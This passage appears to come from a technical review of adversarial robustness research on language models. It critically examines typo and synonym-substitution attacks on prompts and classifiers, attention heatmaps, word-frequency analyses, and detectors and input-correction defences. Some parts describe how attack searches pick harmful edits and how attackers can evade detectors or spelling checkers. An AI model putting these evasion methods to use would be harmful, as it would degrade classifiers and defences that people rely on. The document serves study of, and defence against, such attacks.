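| Characters | DeepWordBug | "iestructor", "answex" | 0.17 |
| Words | TextFooler | "address" for "answer" | 0.31 |
| Words | BertAttack | "sum" for "answer" | 0.33 |
| Sentences | CheckList | "KjPJJ2a7RB" at the end | 0.12 |
| Sentences | StressTest | "and false is not true" at the end | 0.11 |
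| Meaning | Translation from another language | "Compute the result of" | 0.22 |

Replacing words reduced performance the most. The introduction to *PromptRobust* gives an average drop of 39% for word-level attacks, but the results section gives 33%, which is much closer to the two rates in the table.

Some of this damage occurs because the alteration changes the prompt's meaning. For example, "Calculate the address" is a different instruction from "calculate the answer", so a wrong answer to it is weak evidence of fragility. Five volunteers compared 100 altered prompts with the originals and on average accepted at least 85% as equivalent. Excluding the rejected prompts lowers the word-level rates only slightly, to 0.29 and 0.31. But the volunteers were lenient. They accepted, for example, "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with".

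The attacks also search for harmful alterations, which takes about 100 passes through a dataset, so the rates are closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary typing. The difference can be large. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) added mistakes typical of language learners to sentences that BERT had labelled correctly. On film sentences, mistakes in random places changed 4.7% of the labels. The most effective search for harmful mistakes changed 58.5%, although it altered fewer words.

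The average drop rate was 0.69 for Vicuna, 0.51 for Llama 2, 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.13 for T5-large, and 0.08 for both UL2 and GPT-4. Vicuna's rate is hard to interpret because the model did badly even with clean prompts. It averaged 21% on film sentences with two possible labels, where guessing would give about 50%. Its drop rate on that task was 0.83, a loss of roughly 18 percentage points. ChatGPT lost about 16 points on the same task, but from a score of 93%, so its drop rate was only 0.17.

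GPT-4's low drop rate probably overstates its robustness. Searching for adversarial prompts on GPT-4 itself was too expensive, so the researchers tested it with prompts optimized against ChatGPT, and such prompts usually lower other models' performance less. On T5-large, for example, BertAttack's drop rate was 0.21 with prompts made for that model and 0.05 with prompts made for ChatGPT. GPT-4 also did much worse on a dataset whose samples were adversarial too. TextFooler's prompts cut its average accuracy there from 66.9% to 10.7%.

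### Scores that contain no attention

To explain the errors, Zhu and colleagues took inputs that a model had classified correctly with the clean prompt but wrongly with the altered one, and coloured their words. With clean prompts, the darkest words were those that reveal the sample's sentiment, such as "lazy". With a misspelt prompt, the colour moved from "awful" in the sample to "Qetermine" in the instruction. In another example, a random string at the end of the prompt turned dark while "good" became paler. They describe these changes as attention being diverted from the text that the model should classify.

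They call their two scores "Attention by Gradient" and "Attention by Deletion". For a word $w$ made up of one or more tokens $t$, the raw scores are

$$r_w^{\text{grad}}=\Big\lVert\sum_{t\in w}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial t}\Big\rVert,\qquad r_w^{\text{del}}=\big|\mathcal L(x)-\mathcal L(x_{-w})\big|,$$

where $x$ is now the whole input, including the prompt, and $x_{-w}$ is the input without the word. These are versions of the gradient score and the leave-one-out score, and neither uses an attention weight. The researchers then rescale the scores within each input, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

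$$s_w=\frac{r_w-\min r}{\max r-\min r}.$$

They report that the two methods gave similar results and mainly discuss the gradient version.

These scores don't measure how much any head attended to "awful" or "Qetermine", so the heatmaps can't show that attention moved from one to the other. The heatmaps still have some value, and may even be better evidence of a word's influence than attention maps would be.

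In *Explaining Explanations*, Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues (2026) trained CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, to tell news from opinion articles. They scored the words of 1,000 articles by relevance propagation and also loosely called the resulting heatmaps "attention maps". The darkest words included markers of reported speech in news articles, and first-person pronouns and evaluative adjectives in opinion articles. The classifier may well have relied on these words, but the experiments for and against attention weights don't settle whether such maps are faithful.

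### Whether the heatmaps support the explanation

The errors in *PromptRobust* must have come from the altered prompts, because nothing else in the input had changed. "Qetermine" may have distracted the model from the sample, or the model may have lost part of the instruction because the word "Determine" was gone. The heatmap's dark shading of "Qetermine" fits both explanations, because the gradient and deletion scores measure only how sensitive the loss is to the word.

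The answer had flipped in every example, so the examples can't show whether dark typos are more common when the model fails. Suppose an attack alters 100 prompts and flips 20 answers. If the typo is the darkest word in 16 of the 20 prompts where the answer flipped and in 64 of the 80 where it didn't, the share is 80% in both groups. A dark typo then doesn't help predict whether the model will fail, even though the 20 failures would look convincing on their own.

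Rescaling also hides the size of the raw scores. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 1, 0.33 and 0, and so do scores of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. The colours are identical even though the loss is a hundred times as sensitive in the first case. A word can also turn pale, as if it had lost attention, when its raw score has not changed. If the raw scores range from 0 to 2 and "awful" scores 2, a typo that introduces a score of 8 and leaves the others unchanged lowers the colour of "awful" from 1 to 0.25.

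Such differences in scale are likely between correct and wrong answers. For the usual loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, the gradient contains the factor $1-p$. This factor is 0.01 for a confident correct answer with $p=0.99$ and 0.8 for a wrong one with $p=0.2$. The gradient score also sums the gradients of a word's tokens instead of averaging them, so a misspelling can raise a word's score just by splitting it into more tokens.

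Zhu and colleagues use the same kind of explanation when an alteration helps. In one example, the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and adding "and true is true" turned a wrong answer into a right one. The heatmap showed more colour on the label "not_entailment" and continued colour on "minnow" and "duck", so they concluded that the added text had sharpened the model's focus. If added text can either distract or focus the model, and we can tell which only from the answer, the explanation can't be used to predict whether an addition will help.

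The benchmark's averages suggest that changes to a prompt hurt performance more by damaging the instruction than by distracting the model. Random strings and irrelevant sentences, which add distraction but leave the instruction intact, did the least damage, while replacing words in the instruction did the most. Worked examples also reduced the average drop rate from about 0.33 to 0.21, perhaps because they show the model the task even when the instruction is damaged. Distraction may still matter for some models, since random strings had an average drop rate of 0.64 on Vicuna and 0.34 on Llama 2.

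### Measuring attention to typos

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different Zhu) measured actual attention weights in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), physical common sense (PIQA), choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset and repeated the experiments with three random seeds.

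They altered 5% to 30% of the words at random, without searching for the most harmful places. One alteration replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("reaspn"), and another swapped two adjacent letters ("porblem"). For comparison, they also inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen the prompt but leave its words intact. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with 10% of the words altered.

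| Model | Clean | Wrong key | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

Fillers had almost no effect on any of the four tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to fragmentation, in which a typo breaks a familiar word into rare tokens. Fillers add familiar tokens instead.

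The attempt to separate fragmentation from prompt length is less convincing. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama scored 69.4% with clean text, 66.2% with neutral padding and 64.2% with wrong keys, which fits the account. But it scored 68.2% with swapped letters, better than with padding. In the main experiment, swapping letters at the same rate had lowered the same model's score by 28 points, and it is hard to see how both results can be right.

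Zhu, Zhang and colleagues computed a "diversion ratio", the share of all attention that goes to the altered tokens. The table gives the ratios for prompts with swapped letters, averaged over all attention layers.

| Words altered | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.101 | 0.122 | 0.186 | 0.307 |
| 30% | 0.172 | 0.211 | 0.299 | 0.527 |

With fillers, the ratio stayed below 0.025. In Llama, it was highest in the middle layers and again near the end. In one example, typos lengthened a GSM8K problem from 48 to 63 tokens, and the model answered 4 instead of 14. The altered tokens received 67% of the attention in four of the middle layers.

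The researchers say that typos attract a disproportionate share of attention, but this is clear only for Qwen. When 30% of the words were altered, the altered tokens received no more than 30% of the attention in the other three models. This comparison is rough, because an altered word may consist of several tokens and an attention sink may absorb much of the total attention. Sinks also make it risky to compare models, since a model that gives less attention to its first token has more left for every other token.

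The diversion ratio was also a weak predictor of errors. Across 4,160 cases in which the model had answered the clean question correctly, a one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.93, while the same increase in the diversion ratio multiplied them by only 1.26. On Llama, altered tokens received less attention in GSM8K than in BoolQ, but swapped letters lowered its score by 28 points on GSM8K and only 8 on BoolQ.

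### Moving attention away from unusual tokens

If typos do harm by distracting a model, making it attend to them less should help. To test this, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues measured how far each token's hidden state $h_j$ was from the average hidden state $\bar h$, and reduced the attention to token $j$ accordingly:

$$s_j=\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert,\qquad \tilde A_{ij}=A_{ij}\,\sigma(-\lambda s_j).$$

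Here $A_{ij}$ is the original attention weight, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\lambda$, set to 0.5 or 0.9, controls the strength. Tokens further from the average lost a larger share of their attention.

They ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B with 200 examples. Accuracy fell in every condition, by up to 31 percentage points on GSM8K. A separate, similar adjustment on 100 examples from BoolQ or HellaSwag also lowered accuracy, by 1 to 4 points. The researchers conclude that attention to the misspelt tokens is useful, because the model needs them to work out the intended word, such as "problem" from "porblem".

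This is a serious problem for the distraction account but doesn't refute it. The method picks tokens by their distance from the average, not by whether they contain a typo, so it may also have suppressed intact tokens that the model needed, such as numbers. Since $\sigma(0)=0.5$, even a perfectly average token loses half of its attention, and total attention shrinks unless the weights are scaled back up. Running the same suppression on clean prompts would show how much of the loss is related to typos.

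### Restoring the clean attention

A second intervention avoids having to choose which tokens to suppress. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues ran each model on a clean problem and recorded its attention scores. They then ran it on the same problem with swapped letters and inserted the recorded scores, the word vectors of the clean text, or both. The two versions had different numbers of tokens, so the researchers matched each position in the altered text to one in the clean text.

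They used 100 GSM8K problems per model and measured how much of the lost accuracy each change recovered:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{A_{\text{restored}}-A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{altered}}}.$$

| Restored | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Word vectors only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

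Restoring only the clean attention lowered accuracy further in every model, and the drop was statistically significant in all but Mistral. Typos had lowered Llama's accuracy by 34 points, so a recovery of −41% means a further drop of about 14 points. Qwen's percentages look extreme partly because typos had lowered its accuracy by only 14 points.

This result is stronger evidence against the distraction account than the suppression test is, because the models attended where they would have without typos and did worse. This is probably because the value vector at the right position no longer represents the right word, so attending to it brings in the wrong content.

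Attention may still contribute to the damage. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, restoring both attention and the word vectors recovered more than restoring the word vectors alone. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues call the two effects "strongly super-additive", meaning that restoring both gains more than the sum of the separate effects. This is partly because restoring attention alone did so much harm, which lowers that sum. By the same measure, the effects are also super-additive in Qwen, although restoring both made its answers worse.

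The intervention probably also lowers accuracy. With clean word vectors and clean attention scores, the model does almost the same computation as on the clean problem, so it should recover nearly all of its accuracy. It recovered 71% at best, perhaps because positions were matched imperfectly. Imperfect matching may also explain part of the loss when only attention is restored.

Other studies of misspelt text interpret attention to typos as repair. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that models attend heavily to the pieces of scrambled words from the first layer on, and suggests that they begin to reconstruct the words there. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) compares attention maps of clean and misspelt inputs to find heads that may help to correct typos, either by concentrating on a few tokens or by attending widely to the context.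 Researchers can therefore read dark colour on a typo as distraction or as repair, depending on what they expect. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) makes similar comparisons for six kinds of altered text and adds patching, a better way to decide between the two interpretations.

### Where alterations do the most damage

If typos mainly destroy content, they should do the most harm where the model can't recover that content from elsewhere. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues examined 237 GSM8K cases that the models had solved without typos. When swapped letters or digits changed a number in the problem, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when the swaps changed only other words. Once the analysis accounted for whether a number had changed, the diversion ratio no longer helped to predict errors.

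They then ran a controlled comparison on mathematics problems that contain an irrelevant sentence. Typos in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while typos in an equally long irrelevant passage lowered it by 2.5, which could be due to chance. The altered tokens drew attention in both cases. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a model can attend to typos without becoming less accurate.

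Results on the parts of a prompt are consistent with this. In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) divided long prompts into components and altered one at a time. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and three open models on medical questions, translation, a password task and code generation. The table gives the average percentage of these attacks that succeeded. For most tasks, an attack succeeded if the output no longer contained the correct answer or working code.

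| Component | Symbols inserted into words | Synonyms | Component deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive (what to do) | 60.4 | 59.7 | 84.7 |
| Additional information | 54.8 | 55.2 | 61.8 |
| Examples | 52.7 | 53.2 | 54.8 |
| Output format | 52.8 | 53.6 | 54.6 |
| Role | 52.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 |
| Control | 54.2 | 54.7 | 61.4 |

The directive was the most fragile component and the role was the least fragile. Deleting the directive did by far the most damage, even though a deletion leaves no strange token to draw attention. "Determine" is part of the directive, so losing that word could have caused the error in the *PromptRobust* example without any shift of attention.

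Most of the other differences are small. More than half of the attacks succeeded even in the control group, where Zheng and colleagues altered no meaningful component. They write that the control had the lowest success rates, but the rates they report for the role, the output format and the examples are lower. They also conclude that changes of meaning do more harm than changes of form, but for the directive, synonyms and inserted symbols had almost the same effect.

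### Results for models of 2026

Larger and newer models still lose accuracy to typos. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and changes in spacing lowered scores by several points even in the largest models it tested. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open models, although padding the prompt affected it relatively little. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that typos in the individual letters of Korean syllables consistently lowered the accuracy of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, and lowered it more than missing spaces did.

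A model that scores well on clean text can still be sensitive to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognizing what a user wants. Qwen2-7B had the best accuracy on clean text, 71.8%. Typos lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 1.3 points and Qwen2-7B's by nearly nine times as much. The other competitive models lost between 6.9 and 26 points. The study used only one random set of typos, so the exact ranking may not hold.

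Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on 100 examples from each of their four datasets, altering 10% of the words.

| Model | Clean | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typos with reasoning than without, although reasoning might have helped it notice and correct them. The researchers suggest that early misreadings carry through the longer chain of reasoning. The test used 400 questions in total, so some of the difference could be chance. For wrong-key typos, the drop rates were 0.10 without reasoning and 0.16 with it. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 0.08 that *PromptRobust* gives for GPT-4, because the newer study placed its typos at random, while *PromptRobust* searched for harmful alterations,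 used a different model and left the samples intact.

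## Word counts in adversarial text

Word counts, like heatmaps, are a way to look for the words behind a model's mistakes, but they need no access to the model's internals. Researchers have used them to study what makes an instruction fragile and what kind of words attacks insert. The counts for instructions are too small to support any advice about wording. The evidence that attacks insert rare words is much stronger, but it doesn't show that rarity makes the attacks work.

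### Fragile and robust instructions

Zhu and colleagues searched the altered prompts of *PromptRobust* for words that protect or weaken an instruction. They called a prompt vulnerable if the alteration cost the model more than 10% of its score, and robust otherwise. The score of a word $w$ is the share of its occurrences that are in robust prompts:

$$f_w=\frac{n_w^{\text{robust}}}{n_w^{\text{robust}}+n_w^{\text{vulnerable}}}.$$

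Zhu and colleagues mainly analyzed prompts for T5-large on two tasks. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, "acting", "answering" and "detection" looked robust, while "analyze", "answer" and "assess" looked vulnerable. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, robust and vulnerable prompts contained largely the same words. They concluded that robustness depends on how a prompt uses words in context, and warned against judging words in isolation.

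They may be right, but there is too little data to tell. Seven attacks on 12 original prompts give at most 84 altered prompts per dataset and model. A word that occurs four times, three of them in robust prompts, scores 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.19 to 0.99. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the four occurrences as independent when several may come from the same original prompt.

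Chance alone would also produce lists of robust and vulnerable words. If 60% of the altered prompts were robust and no word had any effect, then of 100 words that occur four times each, about 13 would score 1 and two or three would score 0. A word with a score of 0.60 would be average rather than slightly robust, so a score means little without the overall share of robust prompts.

The type of prompt also affects the scores. Across all models, the average drop rate on CoLA was 0.43 for prompts without worked examples and about 0.25 for prompts with them. A word that happens to occur in prompts with examples will therefore tend to look robust.

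Differences in attack severity can also distort word counts. T5-large lost an average of 4% of its score when the attack added a random string and about 20% when it replaced words. If attacks often replace "determine", the word will remain mainly in prompts with milder attacks and look robust, while its substitutes will appear mostly in prompts with harsher attacks and look vulnerable. A substitute such as "assess" may look vulnerable because it is fragile or only because a harsher attack inserted it.

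It would be better to change one word in an otherwise identical prompt, apply the same attacks to both versions, and compare the losses.

### Words that a search chose to misspell

Another way to find fragile words is to see which ones an attack picks. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, built a search for harmful typos in questions. It ranks the words by gradient, picks one of the top words at random, and adds a typo by hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, leaving one out or adding a space. It makes a batch of these misspelt questions, keeps the one that makes the model most likely to reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question," and repeats the process on it.

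Mistral-7B solved 43.7% of the GSM8K mathematics problems without typos, 39.2% with four random typos and 27.1% with four typos chosen by the search. Extra spaces were the most common edit. Gan and colleagues suggest that repeated spaces are rare in training data.

Nouns made up 48.9% of the edited words, verbs 16.7% and adjectives 14.9%. Gan and colleagues attribute the high share of nouns to how much meaning they carry. But questions contain many nouns anyway, so we can't tell whether the search favoured nouns without knowing their share of all the words.

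Gan and colleagues tried to adjust each word's edit count for how common the word is. They multiplied the count by $\log(N/df)$, where $N$ is the number of prompts and $df$ is the number that contain the word. The top words for GSM8K included "many", "much", "two", "each" and "total", which fits the later finding that typos do the most harm when they change a number. The top words for two broader sets of reasoning and exam questions included "describe", "which", "all", "an" and "morally".

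The correction does not work as intended. Suppose one word occurs in 500 of 1,000 prompts and the search edits it in 100 of them, while another occurs in only 10 prompts and is edited in all of them. The first word scores 100 × ln 2, or 69, and the second scores 10 × ln 100, or 46, although the search was five times as likely to edit the second word when it occurred. The formula also gives a score of zero to any word that occurs in every prompt. Gan and colleagues take the scarcity of function words in their lists as a sign that the typos target meaningful words, but that scarcity is partly a result of the formula.

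One paper presents a heatmap as evidence that typos misdirect attention. When a typo turned "much" into "muxh", the word became paler and "the house" became darker. In the *PromptRobust* example, the misspelt word became darker. Researchers have used misdirected attention to explain both patterns, but two selected examples can't show which is typical.

GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88% to 81% when each question had eight typos, even though a search had chosen the typos to mislead a different model, Mistral-7B. Gan and colleagues conclude from this test that typos barely affect a model that understands text as well as people do, but GPT-4's average loss of 3.5 percentage points includes questions with only one or two typos.

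### Rarer substitutes

Attacks that replace words leave a clearer trace. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compares the words that attacks removed from film reviews with the words they inserted. It uses the natural logarithm of the number of times each word occurs in the classifier's training data. The table gives the averages for attacks on RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT.

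| Attack | Full reviews, removed | Full reviews, inserted | Film sentences, removed | Film sentences, inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonym | 7.6 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Most damaging synonym | 7.6 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Genetic search | 6.5 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

The first two attacks choose the words to replace at random. PWWS starts with the words that matter most to the classifier. Its gap of 2.5 on full reviews means a removed word was typically about 12 times as common as its substitute. Some of the gap comes from substitutes that never occur in the training data. Without them, the gap for PWWS on film sentences shrinks from 1.9 to 0.8, which means a removed word was typically about twice as common as its substitute.

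The gap is largest for random synonyms, which suggests that it arises mostly because common words tend to have many rarer synonyms, so almost any replacement will be rarer. In attacks on RoBERTa, the most damaging synonyms were no rarer than random ones. In attacks on an older recurrent network they were rarer, and the average for full reviews fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Rarity may therefore have helped to mislead the recurrent network, but there is little sign that it helped against RoBERTa.

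Mozes and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment in which attacks could use only substitutes as common as the original words. The attacks became much weaker. This could mean that rarity matters, but Mozes and colleagues attribute it to the attacks having fewer words to choose from.

If a word's rarity does have an effect, an attention map may not show it. Kobayashi and colleagues found that rare words in BERT have longer vectors than common words but receive hardly any more attention, so a rare substitute can contribute more than its colour on the map suggests.

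### Detecting an attack by replacing rare words

Mozes and colleagues used the frequency gap to build a detector. In one of their examples, RoBERTa labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. After PWWS changed the text to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", RoBERTa labelled it negative with 56.3% confidence.

The detector first finds all words whose frequency is below a threshold, here "impertinent" and "odoriferous". For each one, it collects synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and words with similar vectors. It then substitutes the most common of these candidates, provided that it is more common than the word in the text. In this case, it restores "smart" and "sweet". Finally, it runs the classifier on the new text and flags the original as an attack if

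$$f(X)_y-f(X')_y>\gamma,$$

where $X$ is the text as received, $X'$ is the text after the substitutions, $y$ is the label that the classifier gave $X$, and $\gamma$ is a threshold. The probability of "negative" fell from 0.563 to about 0.001, a difference of 0.56.

Mozes and colleagues set $\gamma$ so that the detector flagged at most 10% of the unaltered texts they used for tuning. The table shows the results for RoBERTa on new texts. Without an attack, its accuracy on these texts was 93.4% for full reviews and 94.9% for film sentences.

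| Texts and attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after substitution | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews, genetic search | 47.7% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 9.3% |
| Full reviews, PWWS | 41.0% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 9.3% |
| Film sentences, genetic search | 40.8% | 61.7% | 57.0% | 11.4% |
| Film sentences, PWWS | 57.4% | 78.2% | 65.6% | 11.4% |

In most comparisons, this simple rule detected more attacks than DISP, a detector built from two BERT networks. However, DISP is also designed to detect misspellings.

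The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice, because most texts are unaltered. If PWWS had altered 100 of 10,000 reviews, the detector would catch about 76 of them and wrongly flag about 921 others, so 92% of its alarms would be false. When Mozes and colleagues limited the false-alarm rate to 1% or 5%, the detector caught 33.6% to 90.0% of the attacks on full reviews, depending on the attack and the limit, and 31.7% to 67.2% of those on film sentences.

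### Common words in rare combinations

A substituted word can be common in the training data but unusual in its context. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) cite a review saying that even very small children will not "be impressed by this tired retread". An attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning", which occurs 22 times in the training data, compared with 6 for "impressed". But "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occur there, while "be impressed" and "impressed by" occur five times in total.

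Lu and colleagues therefore counted sequences of $n$ words, known as n-grams. A text of $L$ words contains $N=L-n+1$ of them, $g_1$ to $g_N$. If $\phi(g)$ is the number of times that an n-gram $g$ occurs in the training data, the n-gram frequency of the text is the average

$$\Phi_n=\frac{\phi(g_1)+\phi(g_2)+\dots+\phi(g_N)}{N}.$$

They ran six attacks on three classifiers, including BERT, using film reviews and news articles. The table shows how the average frequency changed in the altered texts that misled a classifier.

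| Words in sequence | Frequency fell | Unchanged | Frequency rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

Longer sequences are less informative because often neither the old nor the new one occurs in the training data.

The 93.5% for word pairs needs a comparison with random replacements, because people write in familiar word combinations and almost any replacement will break some of them. Some of the new pairs are also rare because they are ungrammatical, like "stunning by". *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) analyzed 2,130 single-word substitutions with an automatic part-of-speech tagger and found that the tag of at least one word changed in 56% of them.

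Lu and colleagues have better evidence that rare combinations cause errors. They randomly substituted words in film reviews to make two versions of each review, one with a lower n-gram frequency and one with a higher one. A convolutional classifier did about as well on the higher-frequency versions as on the originals, but worse on the lower-frequency ones. The researchers did not search for words that would cause errors, so such a search can't explain the difference. However, the rarer substitutes may have changed the reviews' meaning more often.

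Lu and colleagues also used frequency to make classifiers more robust. Adversarial training usually uses the gradient to find altered texts that the model handles badly, then trains the model on them. They instead chose alterations that produced less frequent word pairs. On film reviews, average accuracy under three attacks rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, compared with 68.2% for the gradient method. On news articles, it rose from 59.1% to 85.5%, compared with 86.1% for the gradient method. The two methods may work for similar reasons, because the gradient method also added many rare word pairs to the training texts.

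### Attacks that frequency misses

A detector can examine the vector that the classifier computes from the words, rather than the words themselves. In *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, Raina and Gales (2022) argue that a classifier relies on only a few directions in this vector's space, but an attack also shifts the vector in directions the classifier barely uses. They trained a linear detector with 769 parameters to recognize this "residue" and compared it with the frequency detector. The table gives F1 scores at the best threshold.

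| Texts | Frequency detector | Residue detector |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Tweets | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| News articles | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Spoken English tests | 0.91 | 0.99 |

With equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, a detector that flags everything would score 0.67, so 0.76 on tweets is a weak result. However, the residue detector had an advantage in the comparison because Raina and Gales trained it on examples of the attack it had to detect. They acknowledge that needing such examples is a limitation. But the detector did not depend entirely on knowing the attack, since after training on tweets with replaced words, it scored 0.81 on tweets with three words added at the end.

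An attacker who knows about a detector can try to avoid it. When Raina and Gales repeated their attacks but rejected any word that triggered the residue detector, the share of film reviews on which the attack succeeded fell from 70% to 19%. An attacker would avoid the frequency detector by using only common substitutes, but the preliminary experiment by Mozes and colleagues suggests this would also weaken the attack.

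People can find some common words that mislead a classifier when used as substitutes. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowd workers to mislead RoBERTa by replacing single words in film reviews while preserving the sentiment and grammar. The workers saw how each change affected the prediction. The researchers also ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews, and other people then judged the sentiment of the results.

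| Source | Label changed | Sentiment preserved when the label changed | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic search | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The last column covers only successful attacks that preserved the sentiment. People needed far fewer attempts than the algorithms, but the interface showed them which words mattered most to the classifier, and the count leaves out the model runs needed to calculate each word's importance.

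In one review, a worker replaced "dullest" in "one of the dullest movies" with "simplest", while TextFooler used "neatest" and SememePSO used "deepest". All three versions changed the label. None of these words is as obscure as "odoriferous", so a detector that looks for rare words could easily miss them. The study compares success, sentiment, naturalness and grammar but not word frequency, so it is unclear whether people generally choose more common substitutes than algorithms do.

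A high rate of preserved sentiment doesn't mean that attacks use true synonyms. In the same example, "neatest" is closer to an antonym of "dullest" than a synonym, yet people still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment rating because they judged the whole text, and the rest of it remained negative.

### Rare words in newer models

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested more recent language models on sentences whose words varied in frequency. All the base models assigned lower probabilities to grammatical sentences as the words became rarer, and the rank correlation between frequency and probability was at least 0.979 in each model. A model can find a word unlikely and still process it correctly, so this result doesn't show that rare words cause wrong answers. The effect may also weaken as models grow. *Adam's Law* (2026) cites work by Oh and colleagues (2024) in which larger models predicted rare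 words better.

The frequency detector uses counts from the classifier's own training data, which outsiders usually can't obtain for a large language model. *FreqBLiMP* took its frequencies from a separate collection of texts, and they still closely matched the models' probabilities. So a frequency detector for a large language model could probably use public word counts, but its value would depend on whether attacks on that model still insert rare words.

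## How defences that correct the input are tested

Some defences repair a text before the model reads it, so they need neither access to the model's weights nor retraining. *PromptRobust* lists spelling checks and rephrasing as countermeasures but doesn't test them. Other researchers have tested such corrections since 2018, and their results depend heavily on how strong the attack was and whether they also ran the correction on unaltered texts.

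### Kinds of correction

Suppose an attack misspells "best" in "moviemaking at its best". If the result is "bset", a spelling checker won't find it in its dictionary and will suggest a similar word. But adding a letter can produce "beast", and swapping two can produce "bets". Both are real words, so a checker that ignores context won't change them.

A learned word recogniser is a network that takes a misspelt sentence and predicts the correct word for each position, using both the letters and the neighbouring words. Because it predicts every word, it can also change words that were already right.

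A detect-and-replace system has one component that flags suspicious words and another that replaces them. It can handle substituted words as well as typos. A simple example is the frequency-guided method of Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, which replaces rare words with more common ones.

A language model can also paraphrase or repair the whole text. This method uses the most context. It could remove stray text, such as a random string at the end of a prompt, while a spelling checker can at best turn the string into other words. However, the rewrite may change a fact or a number, or leave out part of the question.

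### What a sound test measures

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of clean texts correctly and 50% of attacked ones. Correcting the input raises accuracy on attacked texts to 75%, which recovers 25 of the 40 lost percentage points, or 62.5%. Because nobody knows in advance which texts are altered, the correction also runs on clean texts, where it lowers accuracy from 90% to 88%.

The correction gains 25 correct labels for every 100 attacked texts and loses 2 for every 100 clean ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than 2/27, or about 7.4%, of the texts are attacked. If 1% are attacked, overall accuracy falls from 89.6% to 87.9%. A study that reports only the accuracy on attacked texts leaves out the loss on clean ones.

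For a system that flags words or texts, the test should also report false alarms. The amount of computation a defence needs matters too. A dictionary lookup needs little, but a language model that rewrites a review has to generate the new version token by token, which can take far more computation than classifying the review.

The attack also has to take the defence into account. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the model's architecture and parameters, from black-box attackers, who see only its inputs and outputs. For testing a correction, this distinction matters less than whether the attacker searches against the corrected system. A black-box attacker who submits texts to a service with a spelling checker gets outputs that already reflect the checker. The search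 will then favour edits that the checker misses, even if the attacker doesn't know the checker exists.

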